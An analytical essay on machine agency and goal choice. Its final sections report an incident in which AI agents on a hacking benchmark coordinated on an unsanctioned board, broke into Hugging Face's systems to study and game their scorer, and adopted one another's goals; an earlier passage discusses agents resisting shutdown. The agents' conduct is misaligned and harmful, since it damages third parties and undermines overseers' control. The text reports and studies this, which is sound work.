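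On this view, John and David lose out because of how they use their vetoes. They could instead refuse any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Suppose they have pepperoni and someone offers anchovy. They have no joint preference between the two, so they may accept. If someone then offers mushroom, they must refuse, because they both prefer the pepperoni they gave up. This rule prevents them from starting with pepperoni and ending up with mushroom, without requiring them to decide whether anchovy is better than pepperoni.

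The rule only forbids choices, so it doesn't by itself secure the gains from the contract. To get those gains, the pair would also have to plan ahead and decide which unranked offers to accept. Wentworth and Lorell could reasonably call such a plan a contract, but it settles only one series of offers and leaves the preferences incomplete for the next, while the contract replaces them permanently. Completing one's preferences is therefore one way to stop losing, but the pizza example doesn't show that it is the only way.

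The dispute matters in practice because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make agents accept being switched off. An agent that collects pebbles and has no preference between running for a shorter or longer time would have no reason to give up even one pebble to disable its off switch. If agents tend to complete their preferences, the pebble collector might acquire such a reason. Wentworth and Lorell regretfully drew this conclusion from their own argument.

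Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, proposes in *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025) that even a highly capable agent is best understood as a coalition of parts that have their own goals and cooperate under rules that give each a reason to participate honestly. Adding up Q-values lacks that safeguard. If the water learner could inflate its Q-value from 6 to 60, the agent would always choose that learner's preferred action. Dulberg's modules have no incentive to exaggerate because training rewards each one only for accurate predictions, but parts that planned strategically would have that incentive.

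Training might produce agent-like modules without anyone designing them. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that a system could acquire several of them if it learned divided preferences by imitating people and was also under strong pressure to optimise. This goes further than shard theory and is only a conjecture.

### How consistent are language models?

If pressure towards one utility function is real, more capable systems should have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that a single scale of value accounted better for the choices of more capable models. Larger models' choices between gambles also came closer to the expected-utility rule. Disturbingly, certain models appeared to value human lives in some countries more than in others.

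Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how questions were presented could considerably change the results of surveys of models' cultural attitudes. A scale of value that fits a model's answers well in one format may not fit its answers to the same questions in another.

A forced choice is also a poor test of completeness, the axiom at issue between Thornley and Wentworth. Suppose a model has no preference between two outcomes and always picks whichever comes first. Averaged over both orders, it chooses each outcome half the time, as it would if it valued them equally. Researchers could separate the two cases by slightly improving one outcome, as with the £100 raise for the undecided doctor. If the model still picked whichever came first, its preferences would be incomplete,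 or it might have failed to notice the improvement. A direct choice between the old and improved versions would show whether it had noticed.

Even perfect consistency would not show that a model had only one drive. The robot with separate food and water learners is perfectly consistent when its learners predict correctly, and nobody could tell from its choices that it had two. These surveys also do not show that training pushed the models towards having a single drive. The models learned from text by people who mostly agree that a large gift is better than a small one, so better imitation of that text would alone make their answers more consistent.

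### From many drives to self-government

Even if the drives merge, or cooperate without merging, the resulting agent may not govern itself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) distinguishes between wanting something and wanting a particular desire to move you to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. When he acts on it anyway, he takes the drug against his own will, even though the desire was his. Frankfurt called a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on a *wanton*.

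The modular robot is a wanton by this standard. Its water learner may outcompete its food learner, but the robot has no way to judge whether it should. Adding more needs, or letting conflict reorganise its wiring, would only make it a more complicated wanton. To meet Frankfurt's standard, a machine would have to represent its own motives, favour some of them as grounds for action, and act differently as a result. For example, a vacuum cleaner might detect that the sight of the table keeps drawing it away from half-finished rooms, and reduce the influence of that motive.

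A designer could build a module that does this, but that raises an objection the philosopher Gary Watson made to Frankfurt. Watson argued that a desire about desires is still a desire, and asked why it should count as what the whole agent wants. If the cleaner's reviewing module merely adds its own score to the total, it is one more competing drive. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire decisively, so that no further question arises, but it is hard to say what would count as doing so in a machine.

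Frankfurt's account also departs from the idea that autonomy requires goals that nobody supplied. He thought autonomy depends on how a person now relates to a desire, not on where the desire came from. A machine could then be self-governing with goals its designers had given it, as long as it endorsed them in the right way. Someone who thinks autonomy requires choosing one's own ends would object that the designers could have supplied the endorsement too.

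In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that a movement is an agent's own action when it comes from a principle that governs the agent as a whole. She draws on Plato's comparison of the soul to a city. When a city passes a law by its proper procedure, the law belongs to the whole city, not just to the citizens who voted for it. Korsgaard rejects the common view, which she calls the combat model, that a person's motives conflict and the strongest one determines what the person does. She objects that this leaves out the person, who becomes only the place where the conflict happens.

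An arbitrator that adds Q-values does not clearly fit either of these models. It takes account of every learner, so it is more than a fight among them. But the robot follows the adding rule without having accepted it, and could not adopt another. Korsgaard allows that animals act, with their instincts serving as the principles that unify them, and the robot might at most be compared with an animal. In her view, human self-government takes more, because people are aware of their motives and so have to decide which principles to act on.

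A more recent proposal requires less unity. *The Mind as an Operating System* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that coherent agency requires governance of a mind's semi-autonomous parts and is compatible with lasting internal conflict. It cites as evidence that people with deep and stable inner divisions can still feel like one person. On this account, a machine would need some way to manage conflicts among its drives, but it would not have to complete its preferences or suppress any drive.

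That standard is easier for a machine to meet, perhaps too easy, since the robot's arbitrator already keeps order between hunger and thirst. Korsgaard's stricter standard suggests a test. Researchers could let an agent set its own arbitration rule, then put it in a situation where that rule frustrated its strongest drive. An agent that rewrote the rule whenever this happened would still fit the combat model, because its strongest drive would determine the rule. If it kept the rule then, but revised it after finding that it regularly left another need unmet, it would come closer to governing itself. The researchers would still have to check that they had not trained it to treat its rules that way.

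## Agents that act without a task reward

A machine that governed its own drives would still need something to pursue. In the examples so far, the reward came from a task, such as collecting dust, or from a bodily need that a designer had chosen. Some researchers remove the task and give the agent an intrinsic reward, which a program calculates from the agent's own experience, for learning about its surroundings or gaining control over them. If intrinsic reward led agents to form goals that nobody had given them, it would be more plausible that reward maximisation can explain how agents choose their ends.

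### Curiosity as prediction error

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for being wrong about what happens next. Such an agent goes to places it does not yet understand, and its predictions improve there. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, developed a version for agents that see images:

reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

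The features are a list of numbers that summarise the next image, the double bars denote the distance between the two lists, and η sets the scale.

The choice of features matters because much of what changes in an image has nothing to do with the agent. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move in a breeze, so an agent that tried to predict each pixel might watch the leaves forever. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Moving leaves don't help with this task, so the network learns features that exclude them.

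They then trained an agent on the video game Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It learned to get through much of the first level, even though jumping over a tall pipe can require choosing the same action up to 12 times in a row. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) extended the test to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Agents using Pathak's kind of features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the researchers used the scores only to evaluate the agents. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

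The agents also tended to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so death only returned an agent to the start. The agents had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so they earned little reward there. If death had led somewhere unfamiliar, the same reward would have encouraged them to die.

Some of this success comes from how the games are designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers use novelty to guide players, so curiosity and a high score often go together. They did not go together in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where a curious agent could score lower than one that played at random. The experiments show that an agent can learn skills without a task reward, but mostly in environments that people had designed for exploration.

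### The television problem

Television static is unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error may never stop watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from its start. Agents with only this reward never found the room, but agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel, these agents learned much more slowly, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

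Pathak's features cannot filter out this television, because the agent's own action changes the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes the agent as having a remote control for a source of noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls the result reward hacking, because watching the television earns the most curiosity reward but provides no useful information.

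Schmidhuber's other proposal from 1991 avoids the trap by rewarding learning progress, the fall in prediction error after the agent updates its model:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

Suppose the vacuum cleaner can visit a spare room or watch a television that shows static. Its error in the spare room starts at 8 and halves with each visit, while its error at the television stays at 5.

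| Visit | Error in the spare room | Learning progress in the spare room | Error at the television | Learning progress at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

If the reward is prediction error, the cleaner visits the spare room once and then watches television forever, because the television's prediction error is 5 and the spare room's is 4. It keeps going back to the spare room if the reward is learning progress instead.

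Learning progress is harder to measure than error, because a program has to compare two versions of its model, and chance variation in the error on static can look like progress. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a method, citing evidence that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore, but describes the general problem as still open. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes another, which rewards improvement in the cumulative prediction error instead of the error on a single step.

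Even with a perfect measure, the cleaner would eventually learn every room in a house where nothing changed, and then have no reason to prefer one action to another. Its rewards in the spare room, for example, can never total more than 8, however often it returns.

### Empowerment

An agent can also earn reward for being able to affect its surroundings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them another option. Empowerment measures such options as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations:

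empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

The current state is s, the action is A, and S′ is what the agent observes afterwards. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the agent's actions can lead to many different outcomes, and the second is small when each action has a predictable outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, p(a), so empowerment describes what the agent could do from a state, regardless of what it actually does.

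If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. The table applies this formula to a robot that moves on a grid.

| Situation | What the robot's actions can do | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Four moves lead to four different squares | 2 bits |
| Corner | Two moves are blocked, so it can reach two squares or stay | 1.6 bits |
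| Flat battery | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Television with one button that picks a random channel | Press or don't press | At most 1 bit |
| Television with a working 64-channel remote control | Choose any channel | 6 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment moves away from corners and keeps its battery charged. Salge and colleagues compare zero empowerment to death, so maximising empowerment gives the agent a reason to stay alive. The pebble collector kept its options open only to get pebbles, but this robot's designer has made keeping them open the final goal.

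A robot that maximises empowerment would have little interest in the television showing random images that distracts a curious agent, but it would be drawn to a working remote control. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to addiction to computer games, which also offer many options and immediate, predictable results. Two agents could also be each other's toy. If each could send any of 32 messages and the other had a different fixed reply to each, both would have 5 bits of empowerment without communicating anything useful.

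Camping results partly from what empowerment measures. An agent that already has many options has little incentive to move, even if it has almost no information about the rest of the world. Salge and colleagues say they did not design empowerment for exploration, and they regard it as a complement to curiosity.

The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only if the agent presses one and then the other (an example adapted from Belikov). The first press has no visible effect, so the agent's empowerment is 0 if it looks one step ahead. If it looks two steps ahead, its empowerment is 1 bit, because the two presses determine whether the lock opens.

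Salge and colleagues describe homeokinesis, in which an agent is rewarded for acting so that its model can predict the results well. Such agents tend to settle in stable places where little happens, so designers have to add something that keeps them active.

### Goals an agent sets for itself

Curiosity and empowerment make some states more attractive than others, but they don't require an agent to adopt a goal and practise reaching it. In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach and colleagues came closer to this by giving an agent a random number, z, at the start of each run. The number stands for a skill, but nobody specifies what the skill is. A second network, q, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses z, and the main part of the reward is

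reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With eight equally likely skills, each has probability p(z) = 1/8. If the second network assigns 90% probability to the correct skill, the reward is log₂(0.9 × 8), or about 2.8 bits. If it assigns all eight the same probability, the reward is 0. The agent therefore learns eight recognisably different behaviours.

However, different behaviour isn't necessarily interesting. Belikov imagines an agent that starts at the centre of a circle. It can divide the circle into slices, take a small step into a different slice for each skill, and stay near the centre. Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner. The reward also gives the agent no reason to combine its skills.

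*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar et al., 2018) describes goal-setting as a game between two versions of one agent, called Alice and Bob. Alice moves around and changes something in the environment, and Bob must undo or repeat what she did. Bob gets more reward the faster he finishes. Alice gets more reward the longer Bob takes compared with her, so her best choice is a task that is easy for her but that Bob can't yet do. As Bob improves, Alice has to find harder tasks, without anyone having to write them.

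Belikov proposes an agent with two levels. The lower level first moves around without a goal, earning a mixture of curiosity and diversity rewards, until it can control its body. The upper level then picks a target, g, and holds it for several steps while the lower level earns reward for getting closer:

reward = distance to g before the step − distance to g after the step

If the agent misses the target, its designers can still use the attempt by treating the place it reached as the goal. The upper level would learn to choose targets that the agent can reach and learn from. This resembles a baby that waves its arms at random, discovers what they do, and later reaches for things on purpose. Belikov proposes the architecture as an experiment and reports no results.

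### Combining intrinsic rewards

Belikov's broader argument is that several intrinsic rewards should work better together because their weaknesses differ. Suppose an agent can change the pixels of an image. Empowerment alone would lead it to produce something like static, since any pattern of pixels is as good as another. Belikov adds a reward for structure, which is high when one part of the image helps to predict another. A blank image scores zero because nothing varies, and static scores zero because its parts are unrelated. But the agent could still draw the same chessboard every time, so he adds a reward for variety between images and a penalty for pointless changes:

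R = α × empowerment + β × structure + γ × diversity − λ × cost

This would discourage the simplest ways of getting stuck. Belikov accepts that the agent might still cycle through a limited set of barcodes and textures. The formula is another weighted sum, so the agent still maximises a single number, and someone has to choose the four weights. Defenders of the reward account can therefore agree with everything Belikov says about combining objectives.

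He also proposes changing the world instead of the reward, so that every action uses energy and an agent with little energy has less control over its movements. Suppose a robot has four actions that always work, giving it 2 bits of empowerment. When its energy is low, half of its attempts are replaced by one of the four actions chosen at random. The intended action then happens 62.5% of the time, and empowerment falls to about 0.45 bits. The toy becomes less rewarding as the robot's energy runs down, so the robot has a reason to leave it and find food.

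Belikov's agent would regulate its energy only because energy gave it control, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's theory a designer has to supply a set point for energy and reward the agent for approaching it. An agent might also chase prey because prey is hard to predict, so Belikov plans to test his explanation by comparing agents with and without the link between energy and control.

### Who chose the ends?

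Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, but people write the formula and decide what it applies to. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future count towards empowerment. If a household robot's sensor reported only the robot's position, the robot would prefer open floor. If the sensor reported only where the family was, the robot would prefer situations where it could control where they went. The formula is the same in both cases, so the difference in goals comes from the designer's choice of sensor.

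A defender of the reward account could reply that nobody chose the agents' particular goals. Sukhbaatar and colleagues did not write Alice's tasks, and a designer using Belikov's two-level agent would not know in advance which targets the agent would pick.

As with the infant's interest in smiles, though, such a goal would be the agent's own only if it could outlast the need that produced it. Belikov's upper level should drop a target once it stops being informative, and none of these experiments tested whether an agent would keep pursuing a target even when this reduced its intrinsic reward. They show that an agent can produce its own intermediate goals, which is an impressive way of choosing means.

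### A controller that receives no reward

In *Artificial Id*, a preprint from September, Shkolnikov (2026) went further and gave the controller no reward of any kind. An "id", a term borrowed from Freud, would be the part of an AI system that decides whether to continue, stop or change what it is doing, while a language model would do the reasoning. Today people write most of those decisions into the software around the model, as objectives, retry limits and stopping rules. Shkolnikov tested whether useful drive could develop in a controller too simple to reason, but did not build the combined system.

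The controller steers a simulated body, like a bacterium in a dish. In the worlds where it uses sensors, it has only 20 parameters. The dish contains two sources that the body can sense at short range, one of which holds food, and a longer-range signal that gives a rough estimate of where the food is. Learning works as follows:

1. Each controller runs the body until an internal clock runs out. The clock runs 20 times more slowly near food.
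2. When the time is up, the program picks another controller at random from those still alive, copies it with small changes, and puts the copy in charge of the same body.
3. The body keeps its position and speed, and the new controller carries on from there.

The controller never observes its clock, and nothing scores its behaviour. But controllers that stay near food last longer, so the program has more chances to copy them. Suppose 10 controllers out of 100 always stay near food and the other 90 never do. Over one ordinary lifetime, nearly all the controllers the program replaces are from the 90. If a tenth of the new copies come from the 10, about 19 controllers will then stay near food. By the same calculation, there will be about 34 after the second lifetime and 56 after the third.

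Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 lifetimes and repeated each condition with three random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. He measured occupancy, the share of time spent in the region around the food, over the last 20 lifetimes. He also hand-coded a weak force that pushed the body towards the food's estimated position, so movement towards the food did not depend on the controllers alone.

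In World 1, that estimate was fairly accurate. Shkolnikov expected the controllers to learn to steer with their sensors, but they learned to push backwards almost constantly. This kept the body too slow for its heading to change, and the backward push and the guiding force together held it just inside the food region. A controller without sensors did equally well by doing the same. A steering controller that Shkolnikov wrote by hand did better, so the selected controllers used an easy solution but not the best one.

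Shkolnikov then made the estimate out of date, so that a constant push was no longer enough. In this second world, occupancy rose from 0.034 in the starting population to 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856 in the three runs. The best constant push reached 0.405, and a hand-written steering controller reached 0.674. Performance fell sharply when he removed the signal showing the direction of the food, so the controllers had learned to use it.

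Halfway through World 3, Shkolnikov either reversed the food sensor, so that left meant right, or moved the food to the other source. He let some populations continue to change and froze others.

| Change after 50 lifetimes | Occupancy when the population kept changing | Occupancy when frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Food sensor reversed | Above 0.405 in all three runs | Below 0.01 |
| Food moved to the other source | 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715 | 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 |

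Recovery after the sensor reversal was less reliable when Shkolnikov fixed the size of the random changes instead of letting it evolve. One such version stayed near zero in all three runs, and another reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048. He acknowledges that three runs can establish little. He also did not compare his method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which might well have produced the same behaviour if a designer had rewarded each step near food.

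Shkolnikov concedes that persistence "supplies a fitness criterion" for the population as a whole. Like natural selection, the experiment has a selection criterion but no reward. It shows that a controller can acquire useful behaviour without receiving a reward, but Shkolnikov doesn't claim, and the experiment doesn't show, that direction can arise without any criterion.

The controllers did not choose their goals either. Shkolnikov wrote the rule that made clocks run slowly near food, and he moved the food. The population then began to pursue a different source without any new instruction. This looks like a change of goal, but it happened because new controllers replaced old ones, not because any single controller changed its goal. Shkolnikov therefore attributes agency only to the population and the body together, and says that the results do not establish self-preservation by any one controller.

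### Autonomy as keeping oneself in being

A controller that stays near food lives longer, which sounds like self-maintenance. Philosophers and biologists in the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies, would disagree. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for an agent:

- *Individuality*: the system's own activity makes it a distinct thing, separate from its surroundings.
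- *Asymmetry*: the system regulates its exchanges with the surroundings, and doesn't only undergo them.
- *Normativity*: its actions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from what it needs to continue existing.

A bacterium meets all three. It makes its own membrane, controls its swimming, and dies if it cannot find food, so finding food is good for the bacterium itself. The vacuum cleaner regulates its movements, but its manufacturer determined its boundary. If it collects no dust, it fails by its owner's standard, but its motor and casing are unaffected.

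Jaeger and colleagues also argue, in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), that an organism has to work out what matters to it before it can solve any problem, and that it can work this out because it constantly produces itself. An algorithm starts with a problem that somebody has already defined. A reinforcement learner, for example, receives a fixed set of observations and actions, and a reward that makes some results better than others. On this view, a richer world or a better-designed reward would make the learner more capable without making anything matter to it.

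This argument also applies to the simulated animals of Yoshida and colleagues, even though they "die" if their nutrients go too far from the set point. They die because a rule in the program ends the run, and nothing in the animal was keeping it intact before that. Shkolnikov's clock is the same kind of rule.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that the hardware matters too. A digital computer suppresses small physical fluctuations so that its code runs exactly as written. In living things, according to Kiefer, such fluctuations are the source of action, and the body's structure only channels them. He therefore thinks simulated agents have no motivation of their own, and that this predicts reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot switches off its camera so that it sees no mess. But animals also pursue rewards that do them no good, such as saccharin, so reward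 hacking is weak evidence that motivation is missing. Kiefer thinks a computer could have its own motivation if its physical processes directly carried out its thinking.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) tries to combine the two approaches by defining an agent as something that sustains itself through a balance of curiosity and empowerment. An enactivist would object that no term in his formula represents the system making or repairing its own parts. Kapelko himself says the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

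### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that agency depends on how a system controls its behaviour, regardless of what it is made of or who maintains it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone would not meet this condition, though its designer might, by redesigning it. Shkolnikov, who also appeals to functional accounts, can say that his evolving populations adapted when the world changed and that his frozen ones did not.

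Functionalists can also point to people who depend on others to stay alive. A hospital patient on a ventilator and a feeding tube can still refuse further treatment, and few people would say the machines make that decision any less the patient's own. A hunger striker acts on a standard that conflicts with staying alive. These cases suggest that choosing one's ends isn't a matter of maintaining oneself.

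An enactivist can answer that the patient's cells are still making themselves, and that no hunger striker would have political goals without being alive first. This is true of every human, so human examples cannot settle whether life is necessary. But a bacterium also makes itself and can't refuse anything, so self-production cannot be what makes refusal possible. Some enactivists, including Di Paolo and Barandiaran, allow for standards beyond survival. They argue that a habit can sustain itself, because practising it strengthens the bodily and mental patterns that lead a person to practise it again. A robot could in principle have such habits without being alive.

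The enactive argument is therefore convincing about self-maintenance, which current reward learners lack, but much less convincing about choice of ends. It still raises a problem for functionalists, because adapting to the world does not make an agent's goals its own. Shkolnikov's populations, for example, adapted well to a rule that he had written. Functionalists need a further condition, such as Frankfurt's requirement that an agent endorse its own motives.

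Enactivists and functionalists would disagree even about a self-repairing machine. Suppose the pebble collector's body were made of pebbles and crumbled unless it kept replacing them. An enactivist could say that pebbles were now good for the machine itself, not just for its owner. A functionalist could point out that the machine might still collect pebbles by the same policy as before and be no more able to choose whether to collect them.

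## What language-model agents show

The simulated animals and Shkolnikov's controllers knew nothing at the start, so anything they pursued had to come from reward or selection in one small world. Most agents that companies build today are language models connected to software tools, trained on vast amounts of human writing before they receive any reward. They can act in a far richer world than a dish or a walled arena, but it is harder to tell where their motives come from.

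### Prediction first, reward second

A language model first learns to predict text. At each word, training makes the word that the writer actually used more likely:

change in θ = α × ∇ log π(writer's word)

Training a language model to predict the next word uses the same policy-gradient step as the vacuum cleaner's doorway example, except that the text's writer picks the action, which is the next word, and the reward is always 1, whether or not that word led to anything good. But to predict a novel about a hungry soldier or a letter from a loyal friend, the network has to learn how hunger and loyalty affect what people do. A model can therefore behave like someone with many drives without bodily needs and before anyone rewards it for its own actions.

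Reinforcement learning follows, usually with several graders. Automatic tests check code and maths, and other models judge how helpful or harmless an answer is. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its reasoning models, describes one way to combine such scores. The model tended to mix languages while it reasoned, so in one stage the developers added a reward for the share of its reasoning in the right language to the reward for a correct answer. If correctness earns 1 point, a correct answer with 60% of its reasoning in the right language earns 1.6, and a wrong answer with all of it in the right language earns 1. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. A later stage added graders for helpfulness and harmlessness.

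The policy-gradient formula takes only one reward, R, so developers have a practical reason to add a model's separate scores together. Once these are added, a point for readable reasoning has the same effect on the update as a point for a correct answer.

Because language-model agents learn from human text, they are not a clean test of either the conflict account or the reward account. If an agent hesitates between finishing a task and respecting someone's property, two drives may be competing, or the model may be reproducing how people write about such dilemmas. The graders work only during training, and none becomes more urgent when the agent neglects it, so they are not drives.

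A language-model agent with frozen parameters keeps a record of what it has read and done, and that record affects its next action. Its aims can therefore shift during a run, even though it cannot change its parameters when those aims conflict.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a particular weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but many found one another on an unsanctioned message board. A large group also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

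Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

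The agents seem to have been trying mainly to get a passing score. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks without the attack.

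Wijk and colleagues took the transcripts of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour and had an AI model label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or a record of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
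| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the model often accepted the agents' viewpoint uncritically. Still, the gap between 97 and 21 is large enough that moderate errors would not change the order.

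OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four behaviours that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents' adoption of one another's goals. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent could stop once it had solved its task, but if the task was impossible it could keep searching until its budget ran out. An opinion article in Mint attributes the persistence to a system that rewards success more clearly than stopping, and calls it a design feature that "looks like human will".

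OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorised contact between agents also increased. OpenAI believes this contact began as a side effect of deliberately teaching agents to work together on some tasks.

### Taking on other agents' goals

One agent with a large budget took over the notes of another that was running out of budget, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the first agent. The agents often passed work on, so an agent might spend hours on a project that had little to do with its own task. One wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

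An agent could also set aside its doubts because of another agent's message. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this would harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and continued.

Of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was spreading, over 90% took part. A few declined after reading the messages and called the activity unethical or malicious. Others objected to a particular tactic. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. Yet the agent that vetoed the email had made two of the discoveries that started the attack. It apparently objected far more strongly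 to deceiving a person than to breaking into a company, much as shard theory would predict of a system with many narrow motives.

These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

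### Which grades of autonomy the agents reached

The agents clearly operated independently, since many ran for days without human direction. They also had a wide choice of means. Without being told to, they appointed coordinators, ran experiments on the scorer, and invented personal mailboxes, rules for putting shared work on hold, and digital signatures to stop agents impersonating one another. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

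The agents in this incident showed little sign of self-maintenance. A large share of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack soon faded. Some had saved their notes on the board in case of a restart, and the agent that started the board had passed its findings to a successor. These steps kept the project going without keeping any particular agent running, and no agent made the hardware or network it depended on.

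Choice of ends is harder to assess, because the answer depends on what counts as the goal that OpenAI had given the agents.

### Did the agents have goals of their own?

An essay in Social Europe from September 2026 argues that the agents at OpenAI did not show agency, which it defines as the capacity to originate one's own goals. This is close to what this account calls choice of ends. The essay proposes refusal as a test, since a real agent can turn down a task because of its own values or interests. The OpenAI agents kept working on tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they broke out of their containment to serve the assigned goal better. According to the essay, agents with goals of their own would have questioned the tasks and tried to escape in order to be free.

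People also carry out absurd or harmful orders, but the author argues that they have to overcome their own judgement or discomfort to do so, whereas these systems have no goals that an order could conflict with. The author attributes the apparent self-sacrifice of some agents to training in teamwork. Copies of the same model refused in some runs and joined in others, so the author attributes the refusals to chance.

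The opposing reading is based on the agents' instructions. OpenAI had asked each agent to obtain a flag by using a particular weakness, and had told it that other methods would fail. The agents looked for a way to pass without using that weakness. If the assigned goal was the task as written, they abandoned it for a goal they had apparently learned in training, which was to get a passing score. The experiments on o3 showed the same gap between task and reward. The essay's description of agents serving an assigned goal "more perfectly" is therefore accurate only if the score was the assigned goal. The essay also wrongly describes all 1,200 agents as attacking Hugging Face, when about 700 did.

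A defender of the opposing reading can make a stronger case, because some agents gave up their own chance of a passing score. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their tasks but would inform the others about the scorer. Most of the volunteers whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote had little to lose, since they thought they had already seen the flag in a way that would disqualify them. One described its utility as perhaps already near zero.

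Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing, and that by ending its run it could raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, adding three passes on average. If it values another agent's pass at a hundredth of its own, the experiment is worth 0.03 to it and it gives up only 0.02, so it volunteers. With a 50% chance of passing, it would refuse. Similarly, the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment on the scorer abandoned its own version minutes before submitting because of the risk to its task. So the agents may have cared about one another's success, but not necessarily very much.

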